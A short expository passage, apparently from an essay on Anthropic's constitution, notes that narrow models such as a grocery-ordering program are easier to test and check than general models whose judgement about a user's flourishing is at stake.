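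Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Askell and Carlsmith note that some specialized models don't fully fit it. If a program only orders Ruth's groceries, its developer can test whether it buys the right items at a good price much more easily than whether it has sound judgement about her flourishing. Ruth can also check the items and prices when the groceries arrive.
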